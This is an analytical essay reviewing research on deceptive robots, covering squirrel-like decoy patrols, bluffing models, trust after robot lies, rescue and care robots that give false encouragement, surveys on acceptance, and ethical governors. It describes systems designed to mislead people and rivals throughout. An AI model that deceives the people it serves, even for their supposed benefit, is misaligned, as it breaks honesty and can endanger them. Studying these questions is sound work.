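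Little is known about whether people punish omissions less when a robot is responsible. *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, 2025), a systematic review of experiments on human-robot interaction (HRI), found that most studies used lies or misleading cues and few examined omission or concealment.

Honesty can also have severe consequences for a weak robot. Arkin told IEEE Spectrum that a threatened military robot might pretend to be able to fight, because being honest about its abilities "risks capture or destruction". Such a robot has a very low *H* in the formula, so almost any bluff is worth trying unless *C* is even lower.

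### A robot that guards its stores like a squirrel

Arkin's group has also built robot controllers that copy deceptive behaviour from animals. The designers largely decide in advance when deception is worth its drawbacks, by choosing what triggers it.

Tree squirrels check on their hidden food, but when a competitor is nearby they visit several empty hiding places. Shim and Arkin, in *Robot Deception and Squirrel Behavior*, gave a robot the same habit. The robot's honest patrol takes it between its stores. It is more likely to choose a store with more items as its next stop, and it waits there one second for each item. When its camera detects the orange marking on a rival robot, it deceives by visiting randomly chosen empty locations instead. It returns to the honest patrol when the orange disappears from view.

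The rival wanders until it sees the squirrel robot, then watches to see whether the squirrel robot stays in one place. In the trials with real robots, if the squirrel robot stayed for more than three seconds, the rival treated that place as a store, drove there and checked for food. If it found none, it went back to wandering.

Shim and Arkin ran 30 simulations with deception and 30 without. The rival took an average of 10.4 minutes to start stealing when the squirrel robot deceived it and 7.69 minutes when it didn't (*p* = 0.0009). They then used two Pioneer robots in a laboratory with two stores and three empty locations. The table shows how many of five runs ended in theft within each time limit.

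| Minutes allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest patrol | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| With deception | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Deception helped only when the limit was three or four minutes. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap in deception's favour as large as the one at three minutes about one time in 12. Shim and Arkin fitted curves to the results, and the curve with deception approaches five thefts about half as fast as the one without, although the paper swaps the headings of the two equations.

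The value of the delay depends on what the robot is waiting for. Arkin suggested to IEEE Spectrum that a robot guarding ammunition could use the tactic to gain time until reinforcements arrive. Assuming the simulated times follow a normal distribution, deception raises the chance that the stores are still intact from about one third to about two thirds if reinforcements need nine minutes, but makes practically no difference if they need 20.

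The controller does not weigh any of this. It deceives whenever it sees orange, even if the other robot is a colleague or help is an hour away. Always deceiving is reasonable within the experiment because a rival that finds an empty location starts wandering again, with no memory of the trick. A failed deception therefore does the robot almost no harm, while an honest patrol leads the rival straight to the food.

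But the experiment left out a third option, in which the robot stayed away from its stores without visiting the false ones. The rival finds stores by watching where the squirrel robot stops, so this might also have protected the stores. The hide-and-seek trials with the Rovio left out the same kind of option.

### Birds that bluff their way into a mob

The squirrel robot risks little by lying, but in the group's model of mobbing birds, a failed bluff can be fatal. *Mobbing Behavior and Deceit and its role in Bioinspired Autonomous Robotic Agents* (Davis, 2012) bases the model on Arabian babblers, which live in the Israeli desert and harass larger predators as a group. According to Georgia Tech's announcement of the work, the commotion can make the predator give up. A bird too weak to escape an attack can bluff by joining the mob and acting like a strong one.

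The model draws on a debate in biology about honest signals. According to the handicap principle, animals' signals stay honest if sending them puts the animal at enough of a disadvantage. Johnstone and Grafen argued in 1993 that such a system can remain stable even with some bluffing. Davis used Grafen's model of dishonesty to simulate when bluffing is worth the risk.

Whether birds should bluff depends on the size of the mob. Arkin reports that deception is the best strategy when the bluffers bring the mob up to the minimum size that makes the predator flee, since no bird is then attacked. In smaller mobs, complete honesty gives the lowest death rate because the punishment for bluffing is high. If that punishment is reduced, some deception can lower the death rate even when the predator does attack.

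Suppose a predator flees from six birds, and four strong birds and two weak ones are present. If both weak birds join the mob, all six are safe. If only one joins, the predator attacks the mob of five, and the bluffer is the easiest to catch. The same bluff can therefore protect a weak bird or expose it to attack, depending on whether the other one also bluffs. The formula still applies, but *q* now has to include the chance that the other weak bird joins.

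The reported result is the group's death rate, which doesn't show whether bluffing benefits the bird that does it. A bluff might save several strong birds and still be a poor choice for the weak bird that makes it. For robots owned by one army, the group's result may be the right measure. When Arkin wrote his overview, his research group was still transferring the mobbing model to real robots.

### What people do after a robot lies to them

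Animal models give no value for *L*, the later harm from lost trust, but experiments with people give some idea of its size. Esposito and colleagues reviewed 16 studies published between 2010 and 2023, with 2,663 participants in total. Their review uses a wider definition of deception than Bond and Robinson's, so it includes some lies that benefited nobody.

One of these was a driving simulation by Rogers, Webber and Howard, in which a robotic assistant lied about the presence of police. Twenty people took part in person and 341 online. Esposito and colleagues report that 45 per cent of the in-person group and 31 per cent of the online group complied with the robot. After the drive, participants discovered the lie. The robot then either didn't apologise or gave a bare apology that didn't admit the deception, a basic one that did, an emotional one or an explanatory one. Trust fell whatever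 the robot said, both in person and online.

The type of apology made a significant difference only online, and accounts of that difference conflict. Esposito and colleagues write that the bare apology left trust lower than the others did. Georgia Tech, where the researchers worked, announced that the bare apology repaired trust best. A table in the review lists a lower *change* in trust for the bare apology. If that means a smaller loss, the table agrees with the announcement. If the bare apology did work best, it may be because drivers who heard only "sorry" took the false warning for a mistake.

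Mistakes also reduce trust. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, report that in their earlier experiments a single error by a robot caused a large loss of trust. To isolate the effect of lying, an experiment would have to compare a lie with an honest error that had the same consequences. In one study in the review, players of a memory card game became less willing to accept a robot's suggestions after it gave them wrong ones, but they could not tell from a wrong suggestion whether the robot was lying or mistaken.

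An experiment with rock-paper-scissors comes closer to separating the two. The robot cheated some players by changing its gesture after seeing theirs, and others by announcing the wrong result. Players tended to see the changed gesture as deliberate cheating and the false announcement as a fault. Both kinds of cheating made the game more engaging than honest play, but players judged the robot's character more harshly when it changed its gesture. A spoken lie may therefore damage a robot's moral reputation less if people mistake it for a malfunction, though it could still make the robot seem unreliable.

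Another study, with only 14 participants, measured trust by how people behaved in a trust game. They gave a robot significantly fewer tokens after it denied its own mistake and blamed its human partner. They also rated it less friendly, kind and responsible, but no less intelligent.

Discovering a robot's lie doesn't always do much harm. In a study with 24 students, a robot refereed a game of whack-a-mole and sometimes misreported who had won, to even out the victories. When the students later learned that it had lied, they were no less willing to play again. They had little at stake, and the lies made the game more equal. Trust still fell when a dishonest round followed an honest one, and it rose when the honest round came second.

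Such mild reactions seem to be the exception. Cruz, Chen and colleagues, in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, cite one study in which discovering the deception did not affect later interactions, and seven in which people thought worse of the robot, trusted it less or were less keen to interact with it again. They also cite an experiment in which trust fell when a robot suggested that it could lie, although participants never found out whether this was true. People might therefore trust a robot less just because they know it has deception software, even if it never uses it.

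Apologies may restore only a little of the lost trust. The University of Michigan School of Information describes a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 22 studies of trust repair, with 3,763 participants. Attempts at repair had a small overall effect, and apologies and explanations worked best. The meta-analysis covered breaches of trust in general, so trust could be harder or easier to repair after a lie than after the average breach.

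Esposito and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence in their review as low to moderate. The studies measured such different things that the reviewers didn't try to combine the results statistically. The participant total is also less impressive than it looks, because one study contributed 1,565 people, or 59 per cent, while several others had between 14 and 48.

### Filling in the formula

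Of the five quantities, *q* is the easiest to measure, because a designer can try a deception on people or robots like the intended mark. The driving study gives only a rough figure for one lie, because a driver may believe that police are ahead and speed anyway, or drive slowly for some other reason.

Experiments rarely report *S* and *C* separately. The 10.4 minutes in the squirrel simulation is an average over visits that fooled the rival and visits that didn't, so it corresponds to *qS* + (1 − *q*)*C*. A designer can compare it with the 7.69 minutes for honesty, but only for that rival and that layout. For a rival that believes less often or reacts more harshly, the designer needs separate values for *S* and *C*, and *C* is usually a guess. The squirrel robot's rival had no way to punish a trick, and the punishment in the bird model is an assumption.

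The experiments indicate the direction of *L* but not a size that a designer could use. Most measured trust with questionnaires, and a drop of one point on a rating scale can't be subtracted from minutes of delay or the value of a cargo. Tokens in a trust game fit the formula better. A designer would also have to know how likely people are to discover the lie, how many will hear of it and how long they will remember it. *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?* (2024), a doctoral dissertation, examines the aftermath of deception and how people deal with deceptive agents over time, but Esposito and colleagues still list long-term effects among the open questions.

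A designer who can't estimate *L* can still calculate how large it would have to be to change the decision. That threshold is *qS* + (1 − *q*)*C* − *H*. At the checkpoint, with *q* at 0.9, the threshold is 3, so the designer only has to judge whether the loss of trust exceeds 3. If *q* could be as low as 0.7, however, the threshold could be as low as −3, and honesty would then be better even if nobody found out about the lie. In that case, the designer would learn more from testing whether the guards believe the robot than from refining the estimate of lost trust.

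## Deceiving someone for their own benefit

Suppose a rescue robot finds a badly injured woman trapped in a damaged building. She will be safest if she lies still until human rescuers arrive, but she may panic and struggle if the robot describes her injuries truthfully. Or suppose a care robot is watching an older man practise sorting his pills. He is doing poorly and is about to give up, and false praise might keep him practising. In their work on the squirrel robot, Shim and Arkin mention such uses alongside military ones, suggesting that deceptive robots might calm victims or patients "for their own protection".

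Neither case would pass the situational test, which requires conflict, because the robot and the person want the same result. Suppose the robot and the woman each get +10 if she lies still and −10 if she struggles, whatever the robot does. The robot's outcome depends entirely on what she does, so its α is 1. But their outcomes are identical, so β is +1, and the test requires a β below −0.33.

Bond and Robinson's definition also excludes these cases, unless the robot counts the person's gain as its own. Shim and Arkin therefore use a wider definition. Following work in psychology, they distinguish other-oriented deception from self-oriented deception, which serves the deceiver.

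### Wishes and interests

One way to fix the test would be to score what the person wants at that moment. The trapped woman wants to get out, so lying still would score −10 and struggling +10. β would then be −1, and the test would return yes.

Wagner and Arkin's model doesn't settle whether the mark's scores should represent the mark's interests or wishes. Wagner and Arkin define the true matrix as the actual outcomes for both agents, which suggests interests. But the program also uses the mark's scores to predict what the mark will do, which depends on the mark's wishes. Interests and wishes coincide for a soldier hunting a robot but not for someone who is panicking.

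A test based on wishes would return yes far too often. It would not distinguish the panicking woman from a patient who has thought carefully about a treatment and refused it, since each wants something that the robot is trying to prevent. To tell them apart, the program would need at least two sets of numbers, one for the person's wishes, to predict what they will do, and one for their interests, to check that the deception leaves them better off. Even then, it would need a rule for whose judgement of those interests to trust. The test would also miss cases where deception might help but there is no conflict of wishes, such as false praise for the man sorting pills when he is calm and happy to continue.

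Deception is useful here even without conflict, because the truth itself harms the trapped woman. Wagner and Arkin's argument that agents with shared interests can rely on true messages therefore fails in her case. An outcome matrix represents what people do, but not how a message affects the person who hears it. A test for other-oriented deception would have to compare how the person fares after a true message and after a false one.

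### Motive, method and opportunity

Shim and Arkin's *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI* (2013) sorts robot deception into eight types, by whether the one deceived is human, whether the deception benefits the robot or the one deceived, and whether it works through the robot's body or its behaviour. A robot that changes colour to match its background deceives through its body for its own benefit. A rehabilitation machine that shows patients less force than they are exerting, so that they push harder, deceives humans through its behaviour for their benefit. It isn't always clear who benefits, however. Shim and Arkin class a robot sheepdog's deception as benefiting the sheep, although the farmer may gain more from it.

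The taxonomy describes a deception whose purpose someone has already chosen. To decide when a robot should deceive, Shim and Arkin borrow three conditions from criminology. The robot needs a motive, which means the situation warrants deceiving someone for their own good. It also needs a deceptive action it can perform (the method) and an appropriate moment to perform it (the opportunity).

Researchers look for motives in situations where people already deceive someone for that person's benefit. Doctors give placebos, and rescuers sometimes play down a victim's injuries. A German nursing home has a fake bus stop outside, which helps protect residents with Alzheimer's disease who wander off to catch a bus home. These precedents show that people consider such deceptions useful, but a robot still has to recognise when a new situation resembles them closely enough to justify deception.

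### One fire victim, step by step

Shim and Arkin propose a method for this in *The Benefits of Robot Deception in Search and Rescue* (2015). It uses case-based reasoning, in which a program finds a stored situation similar to the present one and reuses what was done then. Each case consists of a situation, an action and a benefit score for the victim from −3 to +3. The program works as follows:

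1. Describe the situation by six features: whether the victim's breathing, pulse and heartbeat are normal, the victim's emotion, whether the room temperature is normal, and the reading of a carbon monoxide sensor.
2. Calculate how similar the situation is to each stored case.
3. Take the most similar cases, discard any without a positive benefit, and choose one of the rest at random, favouring higher benefits. If none has a positive benefit, move on to the next most similar cases.
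4. If the chosen case differs from the present situation, adjust its action according to fixed rules.
5. Perform the action, have a human expert score the result, and store it for later use.

If no stored case has a positive benefit, the robot acts honestly.

The possible actions combine speech, gestures, facial expression and distance from the victim. The program starts with an honest action and creates deceptive versions by leaving information out (omission) or showing something false (commission). In Shim and Arkin's example, one deceptive version replaces positive gestures and expressions with negative ones, and another leaves them blank. They call the negative version omission and the blank version commission, which seems to be the wrong way round.

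The similarity of two situations is a weighted average:

similarity = (*w*₁*k*₁ + … + *w*₆*k*₆) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*₆)

Each *k* measures how well one feature matches, from 0 to 1, and each *w* is that feature's weight. Emotion and temperature have a weight of 2, and the other four features have a weight of 1.

In the worked example, the victim is frightened and breathing normally, but her pulse and heartbeat are abnormal. One stored case describes a frightened victim with normal vital signs and otherwise identical conditions. The matches on breathing and gas add 1 each, and those on emotion and temperature add 2 each. Pulse and heartbeat differ and add nothing, so the similarity is 6/8, or 0.75. The robot in that case acted deceptively, with a benefit of +2, so the program selects the same action.

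The program first chooses deception, but an adjustment rule that a person wrote in advance overrules that choice. The rule requires the honest action when at least two vital signs are abnormal, because the victim's life may be in danger. The robot therefore tells the truth. An expert scores the result at +2, and the program stores it as an eleventh case.

### What the stored cases leave out

The program prefers deception if a similar case had a good result, but it doesn't check whether honesty would have been better. The ten initial cases each pair a different situation with a single action. Deceiving the frightened victim scored +2, but no case gives a score for being honest with her. If honesty would have scored +3, the robot has learned the worse action.

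A single score also hides the risk that the lie will fail. The break-even formula for self-oriented lies works here too if every outcome is scored by its value to the mark. Suppose honesty is worth +1 to the mark, a reassuring lie is worth +2 if she believes it, and a lie she sees through is worth −3. The robot should lie only if the probability that she believes it is above (1 + 3) / (2 + 3), or 0.8, but the stored cases don't include that probability.

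The rule about vital signs also has a gap, because it applies only if the victim's vital signs differ from those in the stored case. If an expert entered a deceptive case with abnormal vital signs and a good score, the robot could reuse it on a victim in the same condition without triggering the rule. None of the initial cases creates this problem, because every deceptive case with two or more abnormal signs has a negative score.

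A second rule, for dangerous surroundings, seems to contain a mistake. It requires honesty when the temperature and gas features are both 0. The published definitions use 0 for an abnormal temperature in the first feature and for no detected gas in the second. Read literally, the rule would make the robot honest in a hot room without carbon monoxide but not in a hot room with it.

Experts supplied the initial benefit scores by predicting how each action would affect a victim. Shim and Arkin were still preparing tests with people when they published the method. Their worked example therefore shows how the program reaches a decision, but not whether its deceptions help anyone.

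### Did false praise help?

In *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, Shim and Arkin (2016) tested one such benefit on 34 people aged 58 to 95. The participants sorted pills into weekly organisers while listening to lists of letters. Each list stopped at an unpredictable moment, and they had to name the third letter from the end. They answered ten of these questions, and a small humanoid robot called NAO made a happy gesture for a correct answer and a sad one for a wrong answer. After two wrong answers, the robot began to deceive half the participants by making the happy gesture for later mistakes too. Each participant also did the task without the robot, with feedback from a screen that turned green or red.

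Deception did not improve performance. People who received honest feedback from the robot averaged 6.6 correct answers out of ten, and those it deceived averaged 5.3, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.5). The benefit appeared only in a six-item workload questionnaire, where deceived participants reported less frustration (*p* = 0.044), less time pressure (*p* = 0.009) and less effort (*p* = 0.006). After a standard correction for six comparisons, only the difference in effort would remain significant.

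Shim and Arkin suggest that the deceived participants may have been more motivated and engaged in the task. But the effort question measured how hard people had worked, so a lower score could also mean that the deceived participants tried less. That would fit their slightly lower number of correct answers.

The payment scheme could also explain their lower frustration. Shim and Arkin told participants that they would get $15 for missing at most one question, $10 for missing two and $5 for missing more, if they sorted the pills quickly enough. A deceived participant saw only two mistakes and could still expect $10, while an honestly informed participant who made a third mistake knew to expect no more than $5. Everyone received $15 in the end, but until then the false feedback may have reduced frustration by misleading people about their pay. An experiment with a fixed payment could separate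 this effect from that of encouragement.

People rated feedback from the robot as more trustworthy than feedback from the screen (4.4 versus 4.0 on a five-point scale). This could make a robot more effective at deceiving people, whether that helps or harms them.

Other research offers better evidence that false feedback can improve results. Cruz and colleagues report that when Brewer and colleagues studied the kind of rehabilitation system described above, understating patients' effort led to more effort and better outcomes. That system made people think they were doing worse than they were, whereas NAO made them think they were doing better, so a designer can't assume that both kinds of false feedback work equally well.

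### What people say a robot should do

People may object to a deception even if it helps the person deceived. Cruz and colleagues, including Wagner and Arkin, asked about this in three online surveys of American adults in early 2023. The first survey described a person who might deceive a learner, the second described a robot in the same role, and the third also described a robot but added videos. Each survey went to 100 people, and the researchers accepted 86, 82 and 78 responses, respectively.

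All three surveys covered the same four scenarios. In one, an instructor considers giving false encouragement to a 70-year-old who is learning to sort pills. In another, a swimming teacher falsely promises to catch a child who jumps into the deep end. The other two involve the board game Connect 4, in which the deceiver might play badly on purpose or let an older adult or a child cheat. Respondents answered several yes-or-no questions about each scenario, in which the learner was calm or upset and doing well or badly. The table shows the share of answers that accepted deception.

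| | Human deceiver, text | Robot, text | Robot, with videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill sorting, older adult | 24% | 14% | 23% |
| Swimming lesson, child | 29% | 18% | 33% (no video) |
| Board game, older adult | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Board game, child | 71% | 51% | 51% |

Most answers opposed deception in pill sorting and swimming, whoever the deceiver was. Answers about the board games were more evenly split, and among the figures for robots, only the 60 per cent was significantly above half.

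The videos seem to have reduced acceptance in the older adult's board game and increased it in pill sorting, but the evidence for this is weak. Acceptance changed more in the swimming scenario than in the filmed ones, rising from 18 to 33 per cent between the two robot surveys, although respondents read only a text description both times. The third survey had different respondents, who may also have been influenced by the videos of the other scenarios.

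Cruz and colleagues conclude that people judge a robot's deception much as they judge a person's. Their data support this for the older adult's board game but not for the child's, where acceptance fell from 71 per cent for a human deceiver to 51 per cent for a robot. That gap would be unlikely to arise by chance even if each respondent were counted only once. For the two board games together, their discussion gives rejection rates of 37 per cent for a human, 37 per cent for a robot presented in text and 62 per cent for a robot presented with videos, but the counts in their tables give 33, 45 and 49 per cent.

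### When the learner is upset

In the published counts from the text survey about robots, 39 per cent of respondents accepted the false promise in the swimming lesson when the child was calm and doing well, but only 15 per cent did when the child was doing equally well but was frustrated. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a conflict with the learner's immediate wishes justified deception, because a frustrated learner wants to stop.

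When the older adult was doing well in the board game, acceptance of deception rose from 51 per cent if the player was calm to 63 per cent if the player was emotional. In pill sorting, it rose only from 16 to 23 per cent. A robot therefore can't treat distress as a general reason to deceive. A frustrated board-game player may need cheering up, but a frustrated child at the deep end of a pool may be frightened, and a broken promise could make the fear worse.

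Cruz and colleagues say they can't draw specific conclusions about emotion, and respondents rarely mentioned it when explaining their answers. Those who opposed all deception in pill sorting mostly said a mistake could cause serious harm or death. In the text survey about robots, 61 per cent of them gave this reason, and 38 per cent said a robot must always tell the truth. For the swimming lesson, a third said the child might come to distrust robots or teachers, and nearly as many mentioned the danger.

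Respondents who accepted deception in the board games usually said that it kept the player engaged or that nothing serious was at stake. Those who objected said that a child who is allowed to win won't learn how to play or how to lose gracefully. Some considered it patronising to let an older adult win, an objection that could apply even if the player never found out.

These reasons suggest a more precise criterion than risk, namely whether the person could be harmed by acting on the false belief. False praise for badly sorted pills is dangerous because the learner may rely on it and take the wrong pills. A board-game player who wrongly thinks he won fairly is unlikely to act on that belief afterwards. The criterion also explains why the surveys don't contradict Shim and Arkin's experiment, in which participants sorted pills but the robot misled them only about their memory for letters. In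 the rescue example, a woman who underestimates her injuries is in little danger from that belief while she lies still, but she could be in great danger if she has to decide whether to crawl out.

### How far the surveys can be trusted

The scenarios were hypothetical, and respondents judged what should happen to somebody else. Cruz and colleagues also warn that they can't isolate the effect of risk, because the risky scenarios differed from the safe ones in many other ways. Even the word "game" could have influenced the answers. Their age comparisons in the risky scenarios have the same problem, since the child was always learning to swim and the older adult was always sorting pills.

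Cruz and colleagues' main statistical test treats every answer as independent, although each respondent gave about seven answers on pill sorting, four on swimming and three on each board game. A person who objects to lying will probably object each time, so 246 answers from 82 people contain less information than answers from 246 people. In the extreme case, where each person's answers all agree, the opposition to deception in the risky scenarios would still be clear, but the 60 per cent acceptance of a robot deceiving an older adult in a board game would no longer meet their threshold for significance.

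### Lies about the world and lies about the robot

Cruz and colleagues varied the situation in which a robot deceives, while *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) varied what the deception is about. It used three types of deception distinguished by the philosopher John Danaher. In external state deception, the robot misrepresents something in the world, for example by lying. In hidden state deception, it conceals one of its abilities or internal states. In superficial state deception, it appears to have an ability or internal state that it lacks, such as an emotion.

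Each of the 498 participants read one story about one type of deception. They rated how deceptive the robot was from 0 to 100 and how much they approved of its behaviour from −100 to +100. They also said how they would justify the behaviour and whether anyone else had been deceptive.

Participants rated hidden state deception as the most deceptive type and approved of it least, and they often blamed others besides the robot, such as its designers. They rated the other two types as about equally deceptive, but generally approved only of external state deception. How deceptive an act seems is therefore a poor predictor of whether people will excuse it.

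This finding matters for Shim and Arkin's method, which relies heavily on gestures and facial expressions. Their program classifies a happy gesture as honest if the situation is good, but under Danaher's scheme a robot that displays happiness it doesn't have may be deceiving superficially. NAO's false praise combined both types of deception, because its gesture misreported the answer and also displayed joy. A designer who wanted a robot to misreport the answer without displaying joy could use a plain signal such as the green screen.

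Each type of deception appeared in only one story, and the stories were set in medical, household and retail settings. The ratings could therefore reflect a story's setting or stakes as well as its type of deception. In *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024), a Frontiers news article republished by AIhub, Rosero said that such written scenarios provide baseline findings for further experiments to confirm or dispute, and that real or simulated encounters with robots would probably reveal more.

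### Using people's answers in a robot

A designer could program a robot to deceive only where most people approve. Under this rule, the robot would not deceive anyone about pill sorting or swimming, since the surveys agree on both. For the older adult's board game, deception would be allowed based on the text survey, where 60 per cent approved, but the video survey, at 52 per cent, would be too close to call.

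Approval also doesn't measure benefit. Respondents can say whether a false promise to a child seems acceptable, but not whether it helps the child learn to swim. Shim and Arkin's stored scores are meant to measure benefit, but they leave out whether the mark or anyone else would approve. A program could require both approval and benefit, and score the effects of the honest and deceptive actions separately. It would also need to record how the mark is likely to act on the false belief. None of the six features in the fire example describes this.

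People also differ in how willing they are to accept helpful deception. The older adults in Shim and Arkin's experiment gave an average rating of 3.2 out of 5 to the statement that a robot may hide or misrepresent information if this helps humans, and 3 to the statement that a robot should always be honest. Their acceptance rose slightly when the question named a specific context. Individual ratings typically differed from these averages by about a point, so some participants leaned towards accepting helpful deception and others towards rejecting it. A care robot that works with the same person every day could ask in advance whether they want encouragement even when they are doing badly, but a rescue robot that has just found a stranger has no chance to do this.

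## Rules that forbid or permit a deception

Suppose a gang of burglars owns a robot that hides in one of two corridors while a police officer searches for it. The payoffs are the same as for the military robot at the besieged base, so the situational test again returns yes. Many people would accept a false trail from the military robot but not from the burglars' robot, because they would be judging who is in the right, which an outcome matrix does not include.

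Wagner and Arkin say that a situation "warrants" deception if it passes their test. The word can mean that deception would benefit the deceiver or that it would be justified, and their test checks only conditions for the first. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, an overview of their research on robot ethics, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner use both meanings. They write that the deceiver must decide whether a situation "justifies" deception, and that a hiding robot must recognise when the situation "demands" it. They also say deception may sometimes be "morally warranted", and mention panicking disaster victims and Alzheimer's patients who need treatment. The burglars' robot passes the test, but these people's situations fail it if the matrix records what is good for them, as the rescue example showed.

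Wagner and Arkin devote two paragraphs of their 2011 article to ethics. They concede that others could use their methods for "nefarious purposes". They ask for guidelines and want professional societies to take up the request before problems arise. They propose no rule themselves, and the guidelines they request are for the people who build robots, not a check that a robot could run.

Arkin's *The Ethics of Robotic Deception* contrasts Kant's ethics, in which lying is fundamentally wrong, with utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences and might approve of a lie that calms someone during a rescue or helps manage a patient with dementia. Arkin doesn't argue for either side. He notes that researchers have no guidelines, and asks how anyone could ensure that only the military uses deceptive methods. A later version adds that an initiative of the engineering association IEEE was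 taking up these questions.

The ethics guideline *When, if ever, and under which circumstances, is deception performed by affective systems acceptable?* requires the designer to give a reasonable justification for any deception and recommends that an outside authority, such as a licensing body, certify it. People would then settle the moral question in advance, but the robot would still have to recognise whether the certificate covers its situation.

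### A component that blocks actions

Arkin's group had already built software that applies written rules while a robot is running, though for weapons and not for lies. The ethical governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits, sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that performs it. It considers an attack only if the robot has authority to use lethal force and has identified the target with enough certainty. It then works as follows:

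1. Turn sensor readings and mission data into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is near a medical facility".
2. Compare these statements with every active prohibition, drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, block the attack.
3. Check whether at least one obligation requires the attack. If none does, block it.
4. Search for the weapon, aim and firing position most likely to stop the target with the least collateral damage. If no option is proportionate, block the attack.
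5. After blocking an attack, report the reason to the robot's planning software and its human operator.

An attack needs a positive reason as well as the absence of a prohibition. Wagner and Arkin's deception program requires neither, and looks for a false signal once α and β pass their thresholds.

Arkin and colleagues tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, loosely based on a real event, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it may attack. Its control software proposes an attack, as it does for every identified enemy. The governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, and the commander receives this explanation. The scenario shows that the governor applies its rule correctly, but the rule protects the cemetery rather than the mourners, so it would not cover a funeral in an open field. Arkin and colleagues also assume that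 the robot can identify targets accurately, which they say was not yet possible in most situations.

Another component, the ethical adaptor, restricts the robot after something has gone wrong. It keeps a running total that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, though they don't claim that the robot feels any. In one simulation, a drone bombs a target after predicting no harm to civilians, but two civilians die and the blast badly damages a building. The adaptor adds:

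0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The first term counts the two deaths. The other two penalise the drone for underestimating civilian deaths and damage by one step each. The factor of 0.75 represents a mission of medium importance. Arkin and colleagues chose the weights arbitrarily to demonstrate the method. The total exceeds the limit for the drone's most destructive bombs, so the drone can no longer use them. After another misjudged attack, the total reaches its maximum of 100, and the drone loses all its weapons until an operator overrides the restriction or a review takes place.

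A designer could apply the same idea to deception. If a care robot's false encouragement caused unexpected harm, the robot would lose permission to deceive until somebody reviewed the case. But the robot would have to learn of the harm, and a person who still believes the lie has no reason to report it. The designer would also need to rethink the importance factor, because it makes the same harm count for less when the mission matters more.

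### Has anyone built a governor for deception?

Arkin and colleagues describe the governor and the deception program in the same article but do not connect them. They propose extending the governor to home and health care. They favour using deontic logic, a formal logic of what is permitted and required, for this extension because the norms of personal care are less clearly written than the laws of war.

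The group later adapted the governor for a robot that helps people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers communicate. Shim and Arkin's *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* describes this version, which is meant to protect the dignity of both patient and caregiver. It decides when the robot should step in between them, not whether the robot may mislead them. According to the project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, the researchers ran the model on a humanoid robot, showed recordings to people aged 60 or over, and asked them in interviews whether the robot had responded appropriately.

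None of these published designs uses a governor to check deceptions. The closest thing in the group's deception software is the rule in Shim and Arkin's rescue program that requires honesty when at least two of the victim's vital signs are abnormal.

The governor's design would suit the task, however. Suppose that the deception program of a care robot has already chosen a false message and must now submit it to a permission check. The designer has written four rules:

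- Block the message if the person could come to physical harm by acting on it.
- Block it if the person has not agreed to this kind of encouragement.
- Block it if it conceals what the robot can do or is recording.
- Allow any other false message only if it benefits the person and no honest message would work as well.

The table applies these rules to an older man who is learning to sort his pills and playing a memory game with the robot.

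| Proposed false message | Relevant facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A happy gesture after he puts a pill in the wrong compartment | He may take the wrong dose | Blocked |
| A happy gesture after a wrong answer in the memory game | He has asked for accurate scores | Blocked |
| The same gesture | He has agreed to encouragement, and honest encouragement has failed | Allowed |
| "My camera is off" | The camera is recording | Blocked |

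The safe alternative to firing a weapon is not to fire it, but blocking false praise is harder because silence can also mislead. If the robot usually comments on mistakes and says nothing about the misplaced pill, the man may conclude that he got it right. The check therefore has to replace the false message with a true one, such as a gentle correction. The original governor's design allows this, because it can also substitute an acceptable action for a forbidden one.

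The check also needs facts that are harder to establish than whether a target is near a cemetery, which a map can show. The first rule requires predicting what the man will believe and do. If the permission check takes that prediction from the same partner model as the deception program, one error can make both wrong. For example, if the robot wrongly assumes that a nurse inspects every pill box, both would classify praising a mistake as safe.

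### Letting survey answers choose

*Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Chen, Arkin and colleagues, describes a pill-sorting robot that uses people's recorded judgements instead of fixed prohibitions to choose between false encouragement and an accurate assessment. The researchers collected 100 survey responses from ordinary adults and 22 valid responses from ethics experts. The experts applied five frameworks: utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care and virtue ethics.

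The robot stores these judgements as cases. Each case describes a situation by whether the learner's performance is acceptable or poor and whether the learner is calm or frustrated. These four combinations appear in each of six sets, one for ordinary adults and one for each framework, which makes 24 possible cases. Each case also contains the probabilities of deceiving and of telling the truth, which the researchers derived from the survey.

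In the published example, an older adult has just made a mistake but is calm and performing acceptably overall. The robot finds the matching case in the utilitarian set, which someone selected beforehand. It then chooses between deception and truth at random, weighted by the stored probabilities. Here it chooses deception, so it makes a happy gesture.

The random draw is a poor way to decide whether the robot may deceive. Suppose the stored probability of deceiving is 0.3. Over ten pieces of feedback in the same situation, the probability that the robot deceives at least once is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. If 30 per cent support is too little to justify a lie, the robot should never deceive in that situation. Chen and colleagues want to avoid repetitive behaviour, which is a good reason to vary the robot's gestures but not whether it tells the truth.

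The two features also omit the most important fact, which is whether a mistake could hurt someone. "Acceptable performance" does not distinguish a harmless slip from a dangerous pill, so the robot in the example may celebrate a dangerous mistake. *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2022) describes surveys from the same project in which people seem to have been more cautious. They were less accepting of deception when the task was risky and the learner was doing badly. The program has no overriding rule that makes it cautious in every such case, and the researchers had not yet tested it on physical robots with people.

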